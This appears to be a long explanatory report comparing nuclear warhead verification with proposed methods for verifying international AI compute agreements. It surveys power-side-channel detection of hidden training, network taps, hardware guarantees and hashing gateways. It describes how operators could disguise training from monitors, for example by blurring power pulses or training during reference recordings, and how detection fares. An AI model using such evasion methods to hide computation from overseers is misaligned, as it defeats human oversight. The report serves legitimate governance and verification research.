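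New START counted the warheads actually on the missile and required a separate cover for each one. It also described the permitted covers in more detail than START had. According to the Senate report, the added detail was meant to prevent disputes.

START inspectors used radiation detectors in a way that protected secret information. They pointed neutron counters at cruise missiles that the host had declared non-nuclear. If the declaration was true, the counter showed only natural background radiation, which revealed nothing secret. If it detected a source inside a container, the host had to open the container. The 1989 neutron benchmark for the SS-20 and SS-25 risked revealing more, because inspectors took readings from real warheads.

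A cover lets an inspector count objects but not confirm that they are warheads. That was acceptable for START, because a country gains nothing by putting dummies on its missiles that count against its limit. But when a treaty requires countries to dismantle warheads, a government has an incentive to hand in fakes and keep the real ones. The inspector then needs to measure the object, and the measurement reveals one of the state's most closely guarded secrets.

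Plutonium gives off gamma rays at sharply defined energies, and an inspector with a good detector can use them to work out the proportions of its isotopes, the variants of the element with different atomic masses. Gamma rays absorbed on the way out indicate what surrounds the plutonium. Each gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,000 neutrons a second, so the inspector can calculate the total mass of plutonium from the neutron output and the isotope proportions. The inspector could then estimate how much plutonium the weapon needs, which would help anyone trying to build one.

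### Attributes and templates

Since the 1990s, designers have had two ways to turn such a measurement into an agreed answer. The attribute approach checks whether an object has properties that both sides chose in advance, for example that it contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons grade and that there is more than a stated mass of it. The template approach checks only whether the object's measurement matches a reference measurement from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

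Checking attributes requires no reference warhead, but a heavy enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three tests above even if it had never been part of a weapon. This wouldn't matter under an agreement to lock away weapons plutonium, because the country would still have handed over the required material. Under an agreement to dismantle warheads, however, the country could hand over the lump and keep a warhead.

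Thresholds also reveal information, because a weapon that passes a test for "more than 2 kilograms" must contain more than that. The host will therefore want a threshold well below the true mass. The threshold must also stay fixed. If an inspector knew that the mass was between 2 and 10 kilograms and could move the threshold at will, each yes or no could halve the range, and five answers would narrow it to 250 grams. A yes-or-no display therefore protects a secret only if the inspector can ask few questions and cannot choose them.

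A template is much harder to fool, because a fake has to resemble a particular warhead in every respect that the instrument measures. But if the host supplies a fake as the reference warhead for the first measurement, later fakes will pass and real warheads will fail. Inspectors could reduce that risk by picking the reference at random from missiles on duty, assuming that no country would arm its deterrent with dummies. The stored template is also secret, and both parties must guard it, the host to prevent copying and the inspector to prevent substitution.

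### From the detector to the light

Both approaches rely on an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only the agreed result. A typical sequence for attributes runs as follows.

1. Both sides test the machine on an unclassified radiation source, so that they can see the right light come on for a known object.
2. The host brings in the closed container with the item. The inspectors check its seals and serial number but do not see inside.
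3. Gamma-ray and neutron detectors record the radiation. They sit with their computer in a sealed enclosure that blocks stray signals.
4. The computer finds the plutonium lines in the gamma-ray spectrum and calculates the isotope ratio. It combines this ratio with the neutron count to get the mass.
5. It compares each result with the agreed threshold.
6. A green light comes on if the item passes and a red one if it does not. No number leaves the enclosure.
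7. The machine loses its data when the power goes off, and opening the enclosure cuts the power.

A template system differs at the fourth and fifth steps, where the computer loads the stored reference and calculates how closely the new reading matches it.

A red light could mean a fake, a faulty detector, a badly placed container or a genuine warhead with a reading close to the limit. Engineers would normally check the data to find the cause, but nobody from the inspecting Party may see it. At Votkinsk both sides could look at a poor picture and argue about it. With a barrier, the parties have to decide beforehand how many repeat measurements to allow and what a second red light means.

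### What the projects built

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York developed one of the first barriers, the Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET), around 1990. Other projects followed.

| Project | Approach | What the machine measured | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET, Brookhaven | Template | Detailed gamma-ray spectrum | Working prototype |
| Trilateral Initiative (US, Russia and the IAEA), 1996–2002 | Attributes | Gamma rays and neutrons | Prototypes and a model agreement |
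| Los Alamos demonstration, 2000 | Attributes | Gamma rays and neutrons | Test on a classified weapon component in front of Russian experts |
| Trusted Radiation Identification System, Sandia | Template | Coarse gamma-ray spectrum | Working prototype |
| UK-Norway Initiative, from 2007 | Attributes | Gamma rays | Joint prototype, exercises with a mock weapon |

CIVET's designers used a computer with no permanent memory, so that the gamma-ray spectrum would not outlast the measurement. Sandia National Laboratories designed its system to collect less detail. The detector could not separate fine gamma-ray lines, and the computer sorted the signal into 16 broad energy bands before comparing it with the template. That was enough to compare one type of weapon with another. If the barrier had failed, it would have leaked 16 numbers rather than a spectrum with thousands of points.

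The Trilateral Initiative came closest to a working inspection system. Under it, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear material, was to monitor plutonium that the United States and Russia had removed from their weapons programmes, some of it still shaped as weapon parts. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, so a leak would have spread weapon secrets beyond the two governments that already had them. The three parties agreed to check for three attributes, which were the presence of plutonium, weapons-grade isotope proportions and a minimum mass. They drafted a model agreement, but neither government put material under it, and the initiative ended in 2002. Russian engineers finished an instrument for checking such attributes, with a 2-kilogram mass threshold, and demonstrated it to American visitors at Sarov in 2009.

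In the boldest test, at Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists measured a real plutonium component from a weapon while Russian specialists watched. Coloured lights showed the results for six attributes: the plutonium's presence, isotope ratio, mass and age, whether the object was symmetrical, and whether the plutonium was metal rather than oxide. The demonstration established that a country could let a rival's experts stand beside such a measurement, but it could not confirm that the lights were accurate, because the Americans had built the machine and chosen the object.

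Britain and Norway faced a harder political problem. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it get them, so even a partial leak could have broken the treaty. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear state and Britain the inspector. The barrier checked a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The exercise tested the procedure well, but it barely tested the protection of secrets because the mock weapon contained none.

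No treaty has yet required inspectors to use any of these systems on warheads.

### What each side has to trust

At Votkinsk, the rules aimed to keep the middle of the missile out of the X-ray image, and a Soviet shield could have kept X-rays off it altogether. An information barrier instead takes the full measurement and then hides it. The machine therefore briefly holds the information the host wants to protect, and the host has to trust that none of it escapes through hidden memory, a radio signal or the timing of the indicator light.

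The inspector has the opposite worry, that the green light reveals too little. It looks the same whether the computer has analysed the plutonium or somebody has wired the lamp to a battery. Inspectors at Votkinsk could see the end of the stage in the X-ray image, but an inspector using an information barrier sees only the light. The more the host restricts the data that can get out, the less evidence the inspector has that the machine worked properly.

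The inspector would like to examine the machine after it has measured a real warhead, but that is when it is most likely to contain traces of secret data. The host would like to supply the machine, or at least keep it afterwards, which would give the host opportunities to rig it. With START's cameras, the two sides could avoid this conflict by letting everyone read the data, but they can't do that with warheads because the data could reveal secrets.

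### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014). They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method never creates the secret picture.

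A beam of high-energy neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors on the far side. Ordinarily the counts would form a shadow picture, like CargoScan's. Before the inspection, however, the host secretly preloads each detector with neutron counts that form the negative of that picture. If a detector should receive *n* neutrons through a genuine warhead, the host preloads it with *N* − *n*, where *N* is a number both sides have agreed. After the exposure, a detector behind a genuine warhead shows

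(*N* − *n*) + *n* = *N*.

Every detector shows the same total, so the inspector sees a blank field.

The random scatter must also be uniform across detectors, or it could reveal the picture. Neutron counts vary by roughly the square root of their average. If the preload also varies in this way, the scatter of the total depends only on *N*, not on *n*. With *N* at 5,000, the totals vary by about 71 in either direction at every detector, so the totals from a detector behind thick metal are statistically the same as those from one behind air.

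A fake makes the detector counts uneven. Suppose 2,000 neutrons should reach a detector that the host has preloaded with a count of 3,000. If the fake lets 2,300 through, the total is 5,300 instead of 5,000, a difference of about four times the normal scatter. Over many detectors, the inspector can spot smaller differences.

The host might try to prepare preloads that suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to present two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector randomly places one set behind the accepted reference warhead and the other behind the item under test. A host who made one set for the real warhead and the other for the fake would escape detection only if the inspector happened to place them as planned. The chance of that is one in two for one round and about one in 1,000 for ten rounds.

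The 2014 paper tested the idea by computer simulation. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues then built a version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). It used detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles in a gel, and it could tell whether arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes matched. The detectors needed no electronics, which leaves far fewer places to hide a trick, but the cubes were much simpler than a warhead.

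A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a related method sensitive to individual isotopes. High-energy X-rays make each isotope in the warhead emit light at characteristic energies. That light strikes a foil whose composition the host keeps secret, and the detectors record only the combined effect of the warhead and the foil. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2018), Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian reported that the method could distinguish stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes in realistic measurement times.

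The South China Morning Post reported in May 2025 that a team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy had trained a neural network on simulated data to tell warheads from decoys by their neutrons. A plastic wall with holes in it scrambled the neutron pattern before it reached the network, which was meant to hide the weapon's shape. However, the trained network itself contains some of the secret information, because it must encode something about warheads to recognise them.

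The zero-knowledge methods are closer to CargoScan's principle than to the barrier's, since the inspector can examine everything the detectors show. But they still depend on keeping the preloads secret. An inspector who learned how many counts the host had put into each detector could subtract them and recover the picture, and a host that could alter the preloads after the inspector's choice could pass off a fake. If the host accidentally sets a genuine warhead a few millimetres out of place, the totals no longer cancel along its edges, and an outline starts to appear in the blank field.

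## What would a sensor that checks an AI agreement measure, and what else would it reveal?

In every nuclear method described so far, inspectors examine an object that the host brings to them. To check an AI agreement, they would have to establish what thousands of computer chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), were doing inside a guarded data centre, perhaps for months. The chips might be training a model by adjusting its weights, or running a finished model to answer its users, which is called inference. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves.

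No treaty limits any of this yet, so the claims that inspectors might check come from proposals. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction. Its example agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the scale of training and restrict some research. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report, governments would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AIs can do. Inspectors would probably have to check four claims.

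1. A site holds the declared number of chips, and no large group of chips is hidden elsewhere.
2. No training run exceeds an agreed amount of computation. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a treaty limit could take the same form.
3. Chips declared for inference are not training a model.
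4. The model that a company declared, and perhaps submitted for safety tests, is the one running.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides such claims into two groups. The first is that declared uses of chips are accurately described and lawful, and the second is that there are no undeclared uses. A cheat needs to defeat only one check, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part.

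### Chips that inspectors can count

Counting chips is the task most like counting missiles under START, because a chip is a physical object that can carry a serial number. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections, video cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake.

The samples could be small. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them to another site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips picked at random from the list, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Sampling does not help with chips that were never on the list, and many chips left the factory before the list existed. Inspectors would depend on purchase records, satellite images, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find those.

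A count reveals relatively little. The locations of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Cameras and visits would reveal more information that the check doesn't need. They could show how the company or agency that runs the site connects its chips and whether it is preparing to add more. At a site that rents out chips, they might also identify customers.

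### Telling training from inference by power

A power meter can give some indication of what a chip is computing, which a camera cannot. In each training step, a chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and updates the weights. These three stages draw power differently, and inference uses only the first, so an inspector with a sensitive enough meter can tell training from inference.

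Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. They took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 openly available language models in training and inference and 25 other workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, when the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory.

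They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not been trained on examples of that disguise. In the fourth, the chip updated only a small set of added weights and spent most of its time on decoy inference. The classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of these recordings, and adding a rule that looked for the update's dip raised that to at least 98 percent.

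Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia chips to record nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at telling training from other work, but only 43 to 87 percent accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. The readings pass through the operator's own software, which could send false ones unless the hardware prevented this.

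An outside probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install one in every server and guard it. A meter on the building's power supply would be much less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw pulses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this pulse as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, and detection fell to 33 percent when it took only one.

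The researchers simulated eight disguises, and only one worked well. It blurred the pulse by widely varying the amount of work in each training step. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute windows without slowing the chips. But a small test model needed 93 percent more computation to learn as much, or 81 percent more after the researchers tuned the disguised training. With a full day of readings, the program still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs.

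The evidence for the building meter is weaker than for the chip probe because all the power traces were simulated. A real site might also have large batteries that flatten the pulses by charging and discharging with each one. Operators have a legitimate reason to install them, since the pulses cause problems for electricity grids. Inspectors could move the meter between the batteries and the chips. They would also have to expect false alarms from lawful work with a regular rhythm, such as running a model over a large batch of documents.

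### What else is in the recording

The classifiers used very little of what the instruments recorded. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each recording of about 50 million readings to 30 numbers. Their classifier told training from inference almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256.

The rest could contain some of the operator's most valuable secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier attacks in which researchers recovered a model's structure and weights from physical signals, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from the record of which parts of a model had processed each word. Rahman and Tajdari describe a case in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables, where an inspector's probe would go, revealed the structure of the model running on it. The attackers could choose equipment suited to extracting secrets, so their results do not establish how much an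 inspector's recording would reveal. An operator could still reasonably refuse to let such a recording leave the site.

A power meter on the building measures thousands of chips together, which should hide what any one chip is doing. It would reveal more about the business, including how demand from users rose and fell, when a training run started and how often it broke down. During training, power use also pulses at a speed that depends on the size of the model, how the developer divides the work between chips, and the hardware. A rival could not work out any one of these from the pulse alone, but might notice when a company changed its methods.

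The chip's nine built-in readings contain no weights, training data or code, which is why Rahman and Tajdari describe them as privacy-preserving. But one of the readings is the amount of memory in use, which is a rough guide to the size of the model.

### How much work the same energy could hide

To check a limit on the size of a training run, inspectors have to know how much computation took place as well as what kind. The natural way to estimate the amount is to divide the energy used by the energy per operation, but the energy per operation varies and the operator controls it.

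In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU. An operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on how many bits the chip used to store each number. Even for 16-bit numbers, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the values the chip was multiplying. A cheat can do the declared work with as little energy as possible, let the inspectors assume that it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

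Their worst case is an A100 that its owner declares to be 42 percent busy with 16-bit arithmetic. The calculation goes as follows.

1. The declared work draws between about 144 and 287 watts, so the inspectors have to accept up to 287. If the operator does it for 144, that leaves 143 watts.
2. The power that the chip uses when idle is uncertain by another 41 watts, which brings the total to 184.
3. A hidden operation on 8-bit numbers costs as little as 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts pays for about 360 trillion of them a second.
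4. The chip has time for them, because it is free 58 percent of the time and handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

The hidden work equals 1.16 times the most 16-bit arithmetic the chip could do in a day. Across 10,000 such chips, that would be just over 10²⁶ operations a year, enough to hide a run at the threshold in the American order.

This overstates the danger, because the hidden operations in the experiment multiplied zeros, which trains nothing, and all the favourable conditions would have to occur at once. A schedule that the researchers constructed to match the energy of honest work still hid at least 41 percent of the chip's capacity. The hidden share fell to 5.9 percent in the most restricted case they considered, where the inspecting Party could re-run the declared work under the same conditions. On the same 10,000 chips, that is about a seventeenth of the threshold.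 But to make the power reading that precise, inspectors would need access to the operator's secret model, data and code, or at least a computer they trust that can use them.

### Comparing the chip with its declaration

Inspectors could check only whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, so they would not need to recognise training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes a version of this in which inspectors record a chip's signals while it does its declared work, then look for departures from that recording. Warhead templates and the neutron benchmark for the SS-20 and SS-25 use the same idea.

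In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current drawn by one H200 running a small language model could reveal undeclared training. He gave a program recordings of the current during inference and idle time, but none during training. During a day of tests, he hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

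The false-alarm figure comes mostly from idle time, because the chip ran inference for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours. That half hour produced no alarms, but it is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips.

The method's main weakness is the reference recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson tested the case where the operator secretly trains a model during the recording. When he added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the program missed every part of a run in which training and inference shared the chip, and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would not have found the problem by testing the alarm with openly run training, because the program still caught that more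 than 99 percent of the time.

The Soviet side could open a canister to prove that the neutron benchmark came from the right missile, but inspectors could not verify a chip's benchmark recording that way. They would have to make sure by other means that the operator could not train during the recording. They would also have to record on several days, because in a rough check, the program flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days when it relied on a recording from a single session.

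This method would also reveal more than the check requires. The recordings have to cover every workload the operator declares, so together they would catalogue its services. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a lawful experiment or a new product. The operator would have to explain what the chip was doing to show that it had kept to the agreement.

### Inside the cables and the chips

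Power readings would probably not reveal whether the declared model was the one running. Two versions of a model with the same structure do nearly the same arithmetic, even if only one would pass a safety test, so inspectors need evidence about the data itself.

One source of evidence is a network tap, a device that copies data passing between servers or, in the strongest versions, between individual chips. Baker and colleagues propose that taps log a random sample of this traffic, which trusted computers would compare with what the declared workload should have produced. Taps that cover all the traffic between chips would require new hardware, and taps placed farther from the chips would capture less. Using the data to confirm that only the declared workload ran is an open research problem. The 2026 experiments described here used power measurements or the chips' own sensors, so there is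 no comparable accuracy figure for taps.

A tap on the network between servers could record far more than a power meter. During inference, the traffic can include users' questions and the model's answers. During training, it includes the updates to the weights. The pattern of traffic is also revealing, even without the content. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that different ways of dividing training between chips produce different patterns. Encryption would hide the content, but the tap would then be of little use unless the operator shared the key.

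The alternative is to build the monitoring into the chips themselves. A chip with the right security features could run only approved system software and issue a signed certificate stating which model, code and data produced a result. The inspecting Party would see the certificate but not the data. In principle, this approach would prove more than a tap while revealing less. Related features already exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried some of them in confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an AI company.

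In practice, it depends on a chip that the operator owns and can tamper with. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the security of current and next-generation chips. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this type made by Intel and AMD. The inspecting Party may also distrust the company that made the chip. If the security failed and let the inspectors in, they could reach everything the chip handled.

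| Sensor | Claim it could best support | Excess information | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and visits | The number and location of the chips | Layout, expansion plans, perhaps customers | What the chips compute |
| Meter on the building | Whether a large training run is under way | Demand from users, timing of runs, hints about methods | The size of the run and which model it trains |
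| Probe on a chip's power cables | Whether the chip is doing its declared work | Model structure, possibly weights | Which version of a model is running |
| Tap on network cables | Whether the declared workload ran | Users' text, weight updates, training methods | Work that the tapped traffic does not show |
| Functions built into chips | Which model, code and data the chip used | Anything the chip handles, if its security fails | Whether the chip's report is true |

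In general, sensors that could verify more about a model would also reveal more of its secrets. Built-in functions are the exception, but only if they are secure.

### Where the comparison with Votkinsk weakens

Soviet engineers would have had to build a new missile or fit a disguise inside the canister to make an SS-20 pass for an SS-25. But an AI operator can change a workload's power readings by changing its software, and can change the software back before an inspection.

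Hiding a run makes it slower or less efficient, which limits the operator. That loss may be the closest thing AI has to the 20-centimetre difference at Votkinsk, but a government with enough spare chips could decide to accept it. The loss may also shrink, since the researchers tried only a few disguises on small models and no opponent had money or years to spend on finding better ones.

The margin for error is also narrower than CargoScan's. In Kimpson's experiment, the program scored each five-second window by how much it differed from the declared work, with an alarm level of 0.629. The best-hidden training scored as low as 0.658, while some declared work scored as high as 0.68, so no alarm level would have caught all the training without flagging some declared work.

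What the sensor should detect is also unsettled. The INF Treaty could define a banned missile by type and dimensions, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being reliable. Models now gain ability from extra computation while they answer, and operators can adapt them after the main training run. One of Kimpson's test runs carried out every step of training but discarded each update, so it trained nothing. The program still flagged it exactly as it flagged real training. A physical signal cannot settle whether that run would break an agreement, so the parties would first have to define training in words.

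A leak could also give away more in the AI case. An X-ray of an SS-25 would have helped American engineers understand the missile, but they would still have had to build their own. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it.

Inspectors checking an AI agreement would have more time than those at Votkinsk. A missile passed the gate once, so inspectors had only one chance to detect it with a scan. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so a meter that misses it in most five-minute windows can still detect it within a day.

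The same long recordings create a risk that the Soviet side largely avoided. The permitted X-ray image left out the middle of the missile, so no later advance in image processing could recover the fuel channel from it. A full power recording contains everything the instrument was fast and fine enough to pick up. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule greatly improved detection of their hardest disguise without new measurements. An inspecting Party that kept its recordings could improve its analysis in the same way years later, and use it to look for weights or users' text instead of training.

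## How could an AI sensor be limited to the agreed information?

The 1989 rules were strongest where they limited what the equipment measured, because an inspecting Party cannot search for secrets in data that was never recorded. An AI agreement could start the same way, with meters too slow or too coarse to pick up much beyond the agreed fact. Some checks need more detail, which has to stay inside a sealed device, in the operator's own storage or behind a mathematical proof, with only a short answer released.

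### Measuring less

The parties would first agree on one quantity to measure, such as the current in the cable that feeds a building. They would then agree on how often and how precisely the meter reads it, and build both limits into the hardware. Inspectors would get a list of numbers. The operator would have to trust that the meter takes no other readings, but could test this by clamping its own meter to the same cable and taking a few of the inspectors' meters apart.

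A treaty meter would need a physical filter, placed ahead of anything that stores data, to smooth the signal before the meter reads it. Taking fewer readings is not enough, because a meter that takes one reading a second still picks up fast changes at the instant it samples, and they appear in the readings as slow ones. Engineers call this aliasing. Kimpson's probe on the H200 had no such filter, so fluctuations above about 100,000 cycles a second leaked into his recordings. They added at most 0.32 percent to the variation he measured while the chip was training, but while it was idle they could be up to 13 times as large as the genuine signal.

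The filter must also let through enough information for the check to work. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the building meter worked at two readings a second but mostly failed at one, so the rate could not go much lower. At the chip, the parties could remove the steady level of the current and keep only its fluctuations. Kimpson and colleagues did roughly this with a probe that did not respond to changes slower than 34 cycles a second and a program that ignored the size of the signal. This setup still flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows.

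The steady level is worth dropping because it carries information about the model. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power use of data-centre GPUs running transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. The traces differed clearly between models with different numbers of layers and attention heads, details that a developer may want to keep secret. The fluctuations may reveal some of the same details. Kimpson tested how well they revealed training but not how much else they revealed.

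*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines another single quantity, the speed of the connections between chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange data very quickly, while inference usually needs much less. An agreement could cap the speed between groups of chips, and inspectors would check the cap without looking at the computation. The operator could not then use those chips for large training runs, even ones the agreement allows.

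Power meters are ordinary products, and the main difficulty is how many would be needed. Baker and colleagues estimate that monitoring every data-centre chip with its own sensor would require making and installing millions of sensors. One per server rack would be far cheaper, but the parties would have to accept larger errors.

### Counting the bits

Limiting a meter's readings also limits how much information it can carry out of a site. For example, if a meter sends one 16-bit reading every second, its readings can carry at most 16 bits per second.

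1. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the meter sends 16 × 86,400 = 1,382,400 bits a day, or about 1.4 million.
2. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, holds 4 trillion bits.
3. Dividing one by the other gives about 2.9 million days, or roughly 7,900 years.

This is the worst case for the operator, in which someone has made every bit of every reading carry part of the model. The meter looks very safe on these figures, but the figures change quickly with more or faster meters.

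| What leaves the site | Bits per day | Shortest time to carry out the model |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no a day | 1 | 11 billion years |
| One meter, one 16-bit reading a second | 1.4 million | 7,900 years |
| One such meter on each of 10,000 chips | 14 billion | 290 days |
| Nine such readings a second from each of 10,000 chips | 124 billion | 32 days |
| A probe like Kimpson's on a single chip | 276 billion | 14 days |

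The cap therefore has to cover the whole site, because a limit that is adequate for one meter may not protect the site when 10,000 meters each have that limit.

Small secrets can get through any of these limits except perhaps the first. One bit is enough to reveal that a secret run has begun, and nine bits can specify a launch date within the next year. A user's 100-word message, which is about 600 characters of 8 bits each, would fit into five minutes of readings from the single meter. If the inspecting Party had already stolen an encrypted copy of the model, it would need only the key, which is typically 256 bits long and would fit into 16 readings. A cap on volume protects the model's weights but does little to protect dates, plans, passwords and keys.

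### A sealed device that releases only the answer

Where a check needs the operator's full data, a machine can examine the data and report only the agreed result. The barriers for warheads worked this way. For AI chips, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a small added processor, perhaps part of the network card, that watches the data going into and out of each chip. It compares the chip's work with rules the parties have loaded and signs a statement of the result. An enclosure around the equipment shows whether anyone has opened it. In a stricter version, a break-in would permanently disable the chip.

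The inspectors learn only whether the operator kept to the rules, but the operator has to trust that the processor has no second function and no hidden way to transmit. Petrie and Aarne would make the design public so that outsiders could check it, and would require a set number of parties, named in advance, to approve any change to the rules.

An AI operator has one advantage over a state protecting a warhead, because its site would hold thousands of identical devices and it could take some of them apart. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample. As with the count of chips, a sample of 300 would very probably expose tampering if 1 percent of the devices had been altered. But a spy may need to alter only one device, in the right server, and a sample of 300 from 100,000 devices has a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

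Baker and colleagues also describe a less ambitious arrangement, in which the two sides jointly secure a small group of computers. The inspecting Party supplies the machines, operates them and guards them against tampering. The operator controls the space around them, including the wires, the radio shielding and the people leaving. The operator's data can go in, but only a pass or fail result can come out. Each side guards against its own main fear, so neither has to trust a single machine completely. The operator's remaining risks are a bribed guard and a signal nobody thought to block.

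Petrie and Aarne guess that developers could accept an extra 1 to 2 percent on the cost of a data centre in ordinary conditions, about 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent if political leaders strongly backed it. The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the price. They estimate that it would take one to four years to build the processor into leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer used for frontier work. Devices added to existing servers would arrive sooner but would be easier to detach. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. A companion overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), listed an open-source processor design and reliable programs for checking the rules as still to be developed.

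### Fingerprints and recomputed samples

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that works as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. An operator who hands over the hash of a record can keep the record private but cannot later alter it unnoticed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would do this for all of a data centre's traffic.

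1. Every cable between the AI chips and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender could fill with a hidden message, and evens out the timing. The two sides generate the random numbers for this together, so neither can choose them.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, along an optical fibre. A passive splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent.
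4. The operator stores the contents.
5. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator takes the matching records to a protected facility, where computers confirm that they fit the hashes, repeat the work and compare the results.

The inspectors learn whether the samples passed. The number of hashes might also show how busy the service is, unless the gateway sent them at a constant rate. An inspector could work out a short, predictable record by hashing a list of guesses and looking for a match, but adding a secret random number to each record would prevent that. The operator has to trust the protected facility, but it doesn't have to trust any processor in the gateway, because it can compute the hashes itself and compare them with its copy from the fibre.

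If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. If only one record in 100,000 were false, the same number of checks would have a 3 percent chance.

The gateway can monitor only data that crosses the site boundary. An operator could train a secret model and keep it on the site without sending any data through the gateway, and guards would have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a drive. Taps on the cables between chips would monitor data moving inside the site, but Baker and colleagues calculate that each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps could keep only samples.

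Recomputing the work is also complicated because AI chips can give slightly different results for the same input. Chips round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can vary. The result may also depend on which other requests the chip was handling at the same time. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator record its random choices, repeat whole batches of requests and use whole-number arithmetic. *DiFR* (2025) instead describes a way to check answers despite the variation.

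Training is harder to check by sampling, because an operator might fake plausible records of a run that never happened. Baker and colleagues would partly counter this by requiring a verifiably random order for the training data, but they accept that a forgery could still pass.

In 2026 the gateway was still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expected a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The storage is affordable. They estimate that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step, so 10 billion tokens would take up about 2 terabytes a day. User privacy is a harder problem, because the operator would have to keep users' messages. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for perhaps a few days, or letting large customers store their own.

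### Proofs that hide their inputs

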